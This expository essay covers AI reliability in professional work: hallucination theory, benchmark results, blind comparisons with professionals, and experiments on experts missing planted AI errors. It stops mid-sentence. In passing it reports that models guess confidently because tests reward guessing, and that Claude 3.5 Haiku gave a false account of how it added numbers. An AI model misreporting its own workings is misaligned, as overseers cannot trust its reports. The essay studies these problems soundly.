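Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the problem to two stages of development. The first is training on text, which would produce false statements even if every sentence in the collection were true. They prove that, under certain conditions,

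error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in telling true statements from false ones,

where the second rate is for a half-and-half mixture of the two. A model can learn to recognise bad spelling because spelling follows patterns. Nothing about a stranger's name indicates the birthday, so a model that has not seen the date cannot tell the true one from 364 false ones.

For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers derive a simpler bound:

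hallucination rate ≳ share of training facts that appear exactly once.

If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much is missing from the sample.

This can be consistent with the finding that leading models have stored nearly all of Wikipedia's obscure facts, because even an unpopular Wikipedia page is part of a much-copied encyclopedia. A detail in a local obituary or the minutes of a town meeting may appear only once. Specialist fields have many such details, so models have probably stored less than 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in those fields.

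The second stage is grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10 per cent sure then gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Developers choose and tune models by such scores, so they end up with models that guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right is worth p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if

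p > L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50 per cent certainty, and with three points above 75 per cent.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, the same researchers tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult factual questions, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

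Some theorists think hallucination can't be eliminated, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. The proof counts any departure from the true answer as a hallucination, which seems to include "I don't know". For a reviewer, that answer is much less of a concern than an invented dosage.

### Whether models can tell when they are wrong

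A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 70 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a model that is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful.

The evidence on calibration looks contradictory. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work which found larger models reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. The stage of training partly explains the difference. Kalai and colleagues argue that predicting text pushes a model towards calibration. Later training on people's preferences favours confident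 answers over hedged ones. The question format also matters, since choosing among four options is easier than producing an answer without them.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test closer to professional fields, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79 per cent right and a net score of 67. That implies about 12 per cent were wrong and 9 per cent were incomplete or declined. So when this model did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time.

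Models have improved quickly. In the April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best accuracy was 57 per cent and the best net score was 33, and the organisation has since removed questions that had become too easy. Models also differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer when they do not give the right one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did so in only 4 per cent of such cases. This rate does not reflect how much a model knows, because a model can lower it by declining often. The next-lowest rate, 8 per cent, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

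A model's disclaimer of expertise is evidence of error only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. "I am not a doctor" fails that test if it accompanies every medical answer. The same test applies to a model's statement that it has no real knowledge and only matches patterns. Its training text contains many such descriptions of language models, and it can repeat one without inspecting its own parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers shows that a model's description of itself can differ greatly from its internal computation.

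A model's numerical confidence scores can also mislead. When Gekhman and colleagues asked their models to rate answers on a scale, the ratings performed poorly. They got better results by asking whether a given answer was correct and measuring the probability of the reply "True", but this method gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.98.

An "I don't know" in reply to a particular question is more informative, at least from a model that rarely guesses, such as Gemini 4. But it shows only that the model could not recall the fact on that occasion, and the fact may still be in its parameters. If a model usually guesses, the fact that it gave an answer is little evidence that it knows the fact.

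### Asking again and asking differently

A reviewer can expect recall errors to be most common in details that few sources mention, in answers to questions that reverse the order in which textbooks usually present a fact, and in statements about names that refer to two things, such as B58. A fluent account of the main points is poor evidence that a model has these details right, because models recall popular facts best.

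Asking the same question again helps because a guess tends to vary while a remembered fact tends to recur. In the *Nature* paper, the researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the model declined. The paper's scores imply these results:

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after comparison | Wrong, after comparison |
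|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The comparison removed a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers and far fewer of the right ones. On these questions, which were chosen to be hard, about 13 per cent of the Gemini answers that passed and 37 per cent of the Claude answers that passed were still wrong. Agreement doesn't prove an answer is right, because a model that gives "BMW" a probability of 0.76 will usually repeat it whether or not it is correct.

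Models are not perfectly consistent even on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best score is 92.4 per cent.

The second attempt should be in a new conversation, because a wrong first answer can influence the next one if both are in the same conversation. Asking for the reasoning before the answer can bring out related facts before the model settles on an answer. Offering several candidate answers may also help, since models can recognise some answers that they fail to produce.

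For the simvastatin question, a pharmacist could ask in separate conversations whether the combination is safe and whether it is dangerous. If the model says yes to both, she can't rely on either answer. Such checks can show that the model is guessing, but they don't supply the missing fact, so she should also attach the drug's official label.

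## Blind comparisons of model work with professional work

Professionals mostly produce finished work, such as a care plan, a contract or a budget, and a model that recalls facts well could still do such work badly. One way to test this is to give a professional and a model the same assignment and have someone else in the occupation judge which result is better, without knowing which one the model produced.

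### How GDPval compares them

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, did this for OpenAI on a large scale. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP and chose the occupations in each with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, pharmacists, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. In one task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every musician's microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

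The published scores are for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released openly. Graders from the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and the unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and explained their choice, which took over an hour per comparison on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because models' outputs have recognisable traits, such as Grok occasionally referring to itself by name.

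Two graders agreed 71 per cent of the time. For a rough idea of what that means, ignore ties and suppose that each grader independently picks the better piece with probability q. They then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 0.71 when q is about 0.82. So a single specialist with an hour to spend would pick the worse piece nearly one time in five. Many of those disagreements probably concern pairs of about equal quality, where a wrong choice does little harm. But one expert's verdict on a piece of work is clearly not a very precise measurement.

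### From 48 to 85 per cent

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the scores, describes two ways to report the results. The win rate counts only the comparisons that the model won, while "wins or ties" adds those in which the grader thought the two pieces equally good. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 47.6 per cent wins or ties. An updated *GDPval* poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues put the top model at about 74 per cent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in about 15 per cent of comparisons.

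OpenAI's later tables, in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, contain no newer score against professionals. The GPT-5.6 table instead uses a ranking by Artificial Analysis, which compares models with one another on the same tasks and converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

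GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points above GPT-5.5, which implies that it would win about 81 per cent of comparisons between the two. Claude Opus 5.5 is first in the current ranking, with 1,866 points. Today's best models would therefore probably do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did, but this is an inference, because the ranking doesn't include the professionals' work.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models have learned only how professional writing sounds. If they had learned only that, people who work in the occupation and had the source files should have preferred the professional's work nearly every time. The models have practical skill in tasks of this kind by the standard set out earlier, which is that professionals accept the finished work without knowing who made it.

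A sceptic could reply that the graders were rewarding appearance, and the 2025 study gives this some support. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall winner, did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did particularly well on following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders therefore did not prefer the most accurate model. The researchers also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by prompting it to, among other things, convert its documents into images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt gave GPT-5 no new knowledge of any occupation, but it removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs.

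Appearance can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they didn't follow the instructions, so the graders evidently read the content.

### How bad the losing work was

Win rates don't distinguish a slightly weaker report from a dangerous one. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore took work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and asked other specialists how bad it was. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker, in a little under half of cases. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were "catastrophic", which covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. In the remaining 23 per cent, the new grader thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

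GPT-5 won 39 per cent of its comparisons in the study, so it lost at most 61 per cent. Multiplying that by the shares of losing work that were unfit for use and catastrophic shows that at most about 18 per cent of all its work both lost and was unfit for use, and at most about 2 per cent both lost and was catastrophic. A firm that sent out 50 such pieces a week without checking them could expect up to about one catastrophic piece a week. GPT-5 is a 2025 model and newer ones lose far less often, but that doesn't show that the worst errors have become rarer in the same proportion.

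It is also unclear how these rates compare with those of professionals, because the specialists rated only GPT-5's losing work. Some of the professionals' losing work may have been bad too.

The bigger gap for expert review is that the study counts only the errors that graders noticed. A well-presented report with a serious hidden mistake could have won its comparison, and nobody would then have rated how bad the mistake was. The graders also had a second version of the same work to compare, which most reviewers lack. If two budgets for one project give different totals, the grader knows that at least one is wrong and where to look, but a manager who receives only the model's budget has no such clue.

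### What the tasks leave out

GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, specialised commercial software or communication with other people. These make up a large part of many jobs. A pharmacist's task in GDPval might be to write a guide to drug interactions, but would never be to telephone a prescriber. High scores on these tasks are therefore not evidence against Collins and Thorne, who argue that models lack what specialists learn by talking to one another.

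Each GDPval request also explains exactly what the client wants, whereas professionals often have to find this out themselves. To test how much this matters, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The 2025 models also did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

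### Documents that catch models out

Models score much lower on tests in which an answer has to be right in every respect. For *GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), professionals in ten fields wrote 100 questions about PDF documents from their own work, such as insurance policies, floor plans and clinical reviews. They also listed the criteria that a good answer must meet, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score, 30.7 per cent, which OpenAI's own table confirms. Scores have since risen slightly. On the *GDP.pdf* leaderboard run by Surge AI, which built the test, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 34.2. Gemini 4 Neon leads a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, with 33.4 per cent.

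This is compatible with the GDPval results. Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a major error on it, and they warn that the scores therefore don't represent document work in general. The pass mark is also strict, because an answer must meet every criterion. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would meet them all only 31 per cent of the time (0.9^11). Artificial Analysis shows an answer by Gemini 3.5 Flash about the genetics of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective tissue disorders. It met ten of the 11 criteria and failed because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype. The paper gives no scores for professionals, who might also miss an occasional criterion.

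The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One question was whether a car insurance policy covered a collision with a motorhome in which someone lived full-time. The models used the clause that grants cover and correctly identified the driver at fault, but they missed the exclusions, which rule out cover for vehicles used as a residence. An insurance specialist knows to look for exclusions. The answers cited a real clause, so a hurried reviewer who checked only that the clause existed would have approved them.

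Another question was about drilling holes in pipe made of a particular titanium alloy. Every model recommended brad-point bits, which is reasonable general advice, but the attached document advised against them for this job. The models applied the usual practice where the document made an exception, much as Claude kept returning to textbook conventions in Schwartz's calculation. A lack of domain knowledge does not explain this mistake, since an experienced machinist who hadn't read the document might well have recommended the same bits.

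*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) presents a similar test built from spreadsheets, with 70 requests in 13 fields. Its requests are closer to the unclear ones that GDPval leaves out. Most don't specify where in the file to look, and 14 require the model to recognise that a figure in the request is wrong or that part of it can't be answered from the file. The models had spreadsheet tools and up to an hour per attempt. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion in 38.3 per cent of attempts, and the median score was 19.3 per cent. Here too, the task writers started from work on which models had failed.

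In one failed attempt, a model had to list certain tenancies from a property workbook. It left out three that qualified only because the tenant had a right, recorded on another sheet, to end the lease early. A filter hid one of the three. This kind of error is especially hard for a reviewer to catch because every tenancy on the list may be correct. The reviewer has to repeat much of the search in the workbook to find the omission.

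OpenAI benefits commercially when models look ready for professional work, while Surge AI, which helps developers train their models, benefits when models look as if they need more training. But the two sets of results are reasonably consistent even if neither is biased, because a model can usually produce work that a specialist prefers to a colleague's and still miss a footnote that changes the answer.

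### Medicine and law

GDPval covers nurses, nurse practitioners and pharmacists but not doctors. Models are usually tested on doctors' work by scoring their answers against written criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. On a related test, HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores of 63.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An answer can lose points for leaving out something useful, so GPT-6 Astra's score does not mean that more than a third of its answers are wrong. OpenAI's table has no score for doctors, so it can't be used to judge whether the model is better or worse than a doctor.

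The neurology cases mentioned earlier do allow a direct comparison, and Claude 3.5 did better on them than two of three human experts. But three experts is a very small sample, and the task was to name a diagnosis from a written description. Someone had already examined the patient and decided which findings were worth recording, both of which are a large part of a neurologist's skill.

A high average score on legal tasks can still leave a lawyer with a lot to check. Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 scored 91.7 per cent on BigLaw Bench, a test made by the legal AI company Harvey. It got a perfect score on 43 per cent of the tasks, so its work on the other 57 per cent had at least one shortcoming. Many of these may have been trivial, but a lawyer who receives the work does not know in advance which documents have a shortcoming or how serious it is.

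Lists of criteria can also miss errors that their writers didn't anticipate. A legal memo could meet every criterion and still cite a case that doesn't exist. To catch such errors, Artificial Analysis's version of a newer Harvey test checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material invention. GDP.pdf's legal questions revealed a less obvious error, which a search for invented citations would not find. The clause that a model cited was usually real, but a different clause governed the matter.

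### New mathematics

The claim that models have no domain knowledge is hardest to defend in mathematics. A proof of an open problem can't be in the training text, because nobody has written it yet, and a single false step would invalidate it even if it sounded like a proof.

During 2026, AI systems went from producing occasional mathematical results to producing large numbers of them. In April, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-5.5 had found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe roughly how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear. In May, Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) described a system from Axiom that had in some cases produced a complete proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems,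 and OpenAI had published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers with the model's launch.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. This small share is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day.

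About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code, written in a language like Lean, that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that mathematicians who rewrite a proof in this form no longer have to check it repeatedly by hand. People still have to read the argument of any manuscript without such code.

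By the definitions used here, these proofs are strong evidence of knowledge and understanding, because a long correct proof draws consequences from its concepts at every step. Mathematicians work largely by recognising which known technique might apply, and their results must still follow from general rules, whatever suggested them. The same is true of a model that combines techniques it has met before. This process could be called pattern matching, but if the term includes proving new theorems, it does not imply any particular weakness.

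A better objection comes from a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026), who commented that people had made significant progress over two decades on one problem solved by AI, and that OpenAI had picked it after hearing that they were close to a solution. That reduces the credit the model deserves for the whole achievement, but it doesn't show that the model lacked knowledge. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and the people who took the earlier steps had failed to complete the last one.

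The successes were probably also selected. The 372 problems are those on which OpenAI had progress to report, and the figure doesn't show how many others the model tried without success. Publishing only the successes requires a way to tell them from the failures. Mathematicians can discard a wrong proof once a person or a program finds the faulty step. A doctor given many treatment plans, some of them excellent, would have no comparable way to pick out the good ones.

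These results apply less to other fields than one might hope, because mathematics suits language models unusually well. Its objects are defined in text, so Bender and Koller's octopus would be at less of a disadvantage with prime numbers than with bears. Mathematics also lends itself to the trial-and-error training described earlier. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems but met every criterion on only about a third of the GDP.pdf questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Surge AI chose its questions because models find them difficult, but an adjuster or a personnel officer would consider many of them routine.

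Even a computer-checked proof needs some expert judgment. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the software guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in code. A person has to read that statement and decide whether it expresses the conjecture in the title. If it doesn't, the software gives no warning that the proven theorem is about something else.

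## Experiments on whether experts catch AI errors

GDPval counts only the mistakes that its graders noticed. Researchers need to know where the mistakes are to measure how many of them experts miss, so they plant errors in an AI's advice, or choose cases where they know the AI is wrong, and see what reviewers do.

A reviewer also has to accept good advice, because someone who rejects everything detects every error but gains nothing from the AI. Let a be the share of right advice a reviewer accepts and b the share of wrong advice they accept, so the detection rate is 1 − b. The difference a − b reflects reviewing skill, and it is zero for anyone who accepts everything or rejects everything. General distrust of AI lowers both a and b, so it doesn't necessarily increase the difference.

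### Lay people and doctors judging skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports separate experiments with lay people and doctors. In the first, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave its own verdict on each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, similar photographs, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that could process images.

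The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but only because people tended to follow the AI and it was usually right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell:

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
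| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Written explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases. Whether that helps depends on how good the AI is. If it is right with probability p, the written explanation changes accuracy by

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

percentage points. That is a gain of 7.7 points for this AI, which was right ten times out of 12, but a loss for any AI that is right less than about 61 per cent of the time. The explanations didn't help people to tell good advice from bad.

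GPT-4V's explanations were persuasive. They rarely described features that weren't in the photograph, but they often applied textbook criteria to ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but a lay person may not know that some harmless moles are asymmetrical too.

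In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. Alone, the physicians put the right disease first 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation of the contrast, which is that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it, because the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong. If a physician defers to the AI and replaces one wrong diagnosis with another, the accuracy score stays the same. The physicians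 also started at only 11.5 per cent, so their score couldn't have fallen by 21 points, as the lay people's did.

The physicians' accuracy is better evidence that they were not simply copying the AI. If they had always put its answer first, they would have been right in about 79 per cent of cases, but they were right in only 33 per cent. The right disease was among their top three in about 60 per cent of cases, so they often seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below a diagnosis of their own. Because of this caution, their first choice was wrong in many cases where the AI was right.

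Because the lay people and the physicians did different tasks, the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if all their right answers came on cases where the AI was right. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure doesn't separate deference from ignorance. Each participant saw only two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 per cent chance of getting each case right would have a 78 per cent chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong, and would then count as deferential. Students know less about skin disease than physicians do, so more of them would count as deferential even if they trusted the AI no more than physicians did.

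### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a fairer comparison, because all the participants did the same task and were good at it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

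When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

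The researchers made up the AI's suggestions rather than taking them from a real system, so the errors may have been easier or harder to spot than real ones. The test also concerned a single rating of an image, whereas a reviewer of a written report can look for contradictions between its parts but has many more statements to check.

### A label that the evidence contradicted

In other experiments, doctors did no better than lay people. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovery with the drug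 and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label.

The effectiveness of a drug can be measured as

P(recovery | drug) − P(recovery | no drug),

which was 50 percentage points for both groups. On a scale from 0 to 100, the physicians rated it at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They also gave the drug to 89 per cent of the first group and only 56 per cent of the second, so the false label denied an effective treatment to many patients who would have benefited.

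In a second experiment with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing. Patients had a 70 per cent chance of recovery whether or not they took it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians' average ratings were 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug was useless, but they gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients. On average, each physician would have seen about 16 of these 30 patients recover after treatment. Only six or seven would have been left untreated for comparison, so by following the advice, the physicians lost most of the evidence that could have shown it to be wrong.

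The claim that doctors do no better than lay people comes from comparing separate studies. Vinas and Matute's team had found the same pattern in earlier experiments with anonymous internet users, but no lay people took part in the new ones. The disease was also fictitious, so that medical knowledge could not help. The new experiments therefore tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict a label, not whether they recognise a medical error. These are different abilities, so the result is compatible with the advantage of experienced radiologists.

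The result may also have little to do with AI. The internet users in the earlier study followed the labels too, although that study did not present them specifically as the work of an AI. In the first experiment with physicians, how often they gave the drug did not detectably depend on their general attitude to AI or on how reliable they thought this one was. Because the instructions didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI, the physicians may reasonably have assumed that someone had. Doctors in a hospital may make the same assumption about a new risk score.

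### Answers about one's own papers

Scientists should be best at reviewing AI answers about papers they wrote. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minnesota and NASA studied what scientists notice in such answers. The researchers built a system that answered questions about scientific papers using Mixtral, a small open model that is now several generations old. From 68 of its answers, they identified 20 patterns of error, such as a missed main point, a wrongly expanded acronym or a finding attributed to the wrong paper.

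Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They read the system's answers and commented freely on any faults, then went through the answers again with a checklist based on the error patterns.

In the free reading, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in their papers. Eight noticed wrong details, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. But only one noticed that it had invented details of citations, such as authors, dates or journals, and only by chance, because the error was in the scientist's own name. According to the paper's table of results, eight noticed invented citation details with the checklist, though the text names only five of them.

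A careful student with a library catalogue could find an invented citation without any scientific expertise. The scientists found the errors that conflicted with what they knew and missed those they would have had to look up. They knew enough to find the others but had no reason to check. While the list was being developed, the system had referred to page 13 of a ten-page article and to table 19 in a paper with four tables. Errors like these are also easy to find once someone thinks to look.

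Their expertise did matter for other errors. One scientist asked how diffractive optics are made and received an answer about their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it didn't answer the question. Another worried that only someone who had read a paper closely would notice that an answer had left out an important section. Many expert reviewers don't know the document that well. A specialist in acoustics who had never read the paper might approve an incomplete summary of it.

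While developing the list, the researchers also found that scientists and a language-model developer noticed different errors in the same answers. Of the 49 kinds of error in their comments, 20 were recorded by both, 15 only by the scientists and 14 only by the developer. For example, the developer could tell that an answer about testing a microphone array lacked detail, but the scientist knew that it had left out the main test.

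The study does not give a detection rate, because nobody counted all the errors in the answers. It also had no group that read the answers a second time without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from the second reading. But a second reading alone would probably not have made seven more people notice the same kind of error. The scientists also knew their task was to find faults, so they were probably more alert than someone reading an AI's answer in order to use it.

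### A wrong grade with the answer key attached

Teachers in Greece had an easier task, because they had the answer key in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 teachers a student's exercise in their own subject, along with a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Someone had supposedly given the exercise 5 out of 10. For half the teachers this was too harsh, because four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. For the others it was too lenient, because only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers also varied at random whether they attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI. Each teacher then gave a grade of their own, and the researchers measured the remaining error:

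gap = |teacher's grade − fair grade|.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who fully corrected it would have a gap of 0.

When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points for a colleague's grade and 1.58 for an AI's, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. Goulas and colleagues report 22 per cent because their regression, which adjusts for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county, puts the difference at 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points for a colleague's grade and 1.81 for an AI's. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades.

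The effect of the AI label is small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. When the teachers thought a colleague had given the grade, they left almost half of a three-point error in place if the grade was too harsh and over 60 per cent if it was too lenient. So they struggled to correct grades even when no AI was involved and the correct answers were marked. Some may have noticed the error but chosen not to correct it fully, because grading is partly a matter of judgement. Several teachers commented that they take account of illness, learning difficulties or a student's family situation, so a teacher who gives 4 for work worth 2 may be doing so out of kindness.

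Professor Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that teachers defer more to a harsh AI because people interpret strictness as competence. The paper supports this by reporting that teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account statistically for most of the effect. But the teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying that choice. The explanation also fits badly with the paper's finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when it was harsh.

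Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers' distrust of AI did not make them more vigilant. The AI label also had a larger effect on teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the evidence for these differences is weak. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that either sceptics or enthusiasts will be good at finding an AI's errors.

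### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

The experiments with radiologists and teachers used invented AI systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that used advice from a real language model, GPT-4o. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual sources. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations for the other half unaltered. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

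Three other physicians scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with the unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the flawed advice.

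These averages include three cases in which the second group also received unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14.4-point fall came entirely from the three cases with planted errors. The fall on those three would then be 28.8 points, and the physicians would have put the correct diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of them. So they probably avoided most of the errors, partly because some hadn't looked at the advice, but they still got far more cases wrong than they would have with good advice.

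The trial cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, because it had no group that worked without AI. Some of the difference between the groups may come from good advice that the second group missed. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but not whether the training helped. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, therefore tested an additional safeguard with 72 physicians.

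### Doctors who give an AI too little weight

Some experts are reluctant to rely on AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection, received a new piece of evidence and could then revise their estimate. Some learned that the evidence was an AI's prediction, and others that it was the result of a dipstick urine test. Both were equally accurate, but the physicians revised their estimates 41 per cent less for the AI. About a third of them largely ignored the AI's prediction.

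The experiment also revealed two errors in how physicians used the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision:

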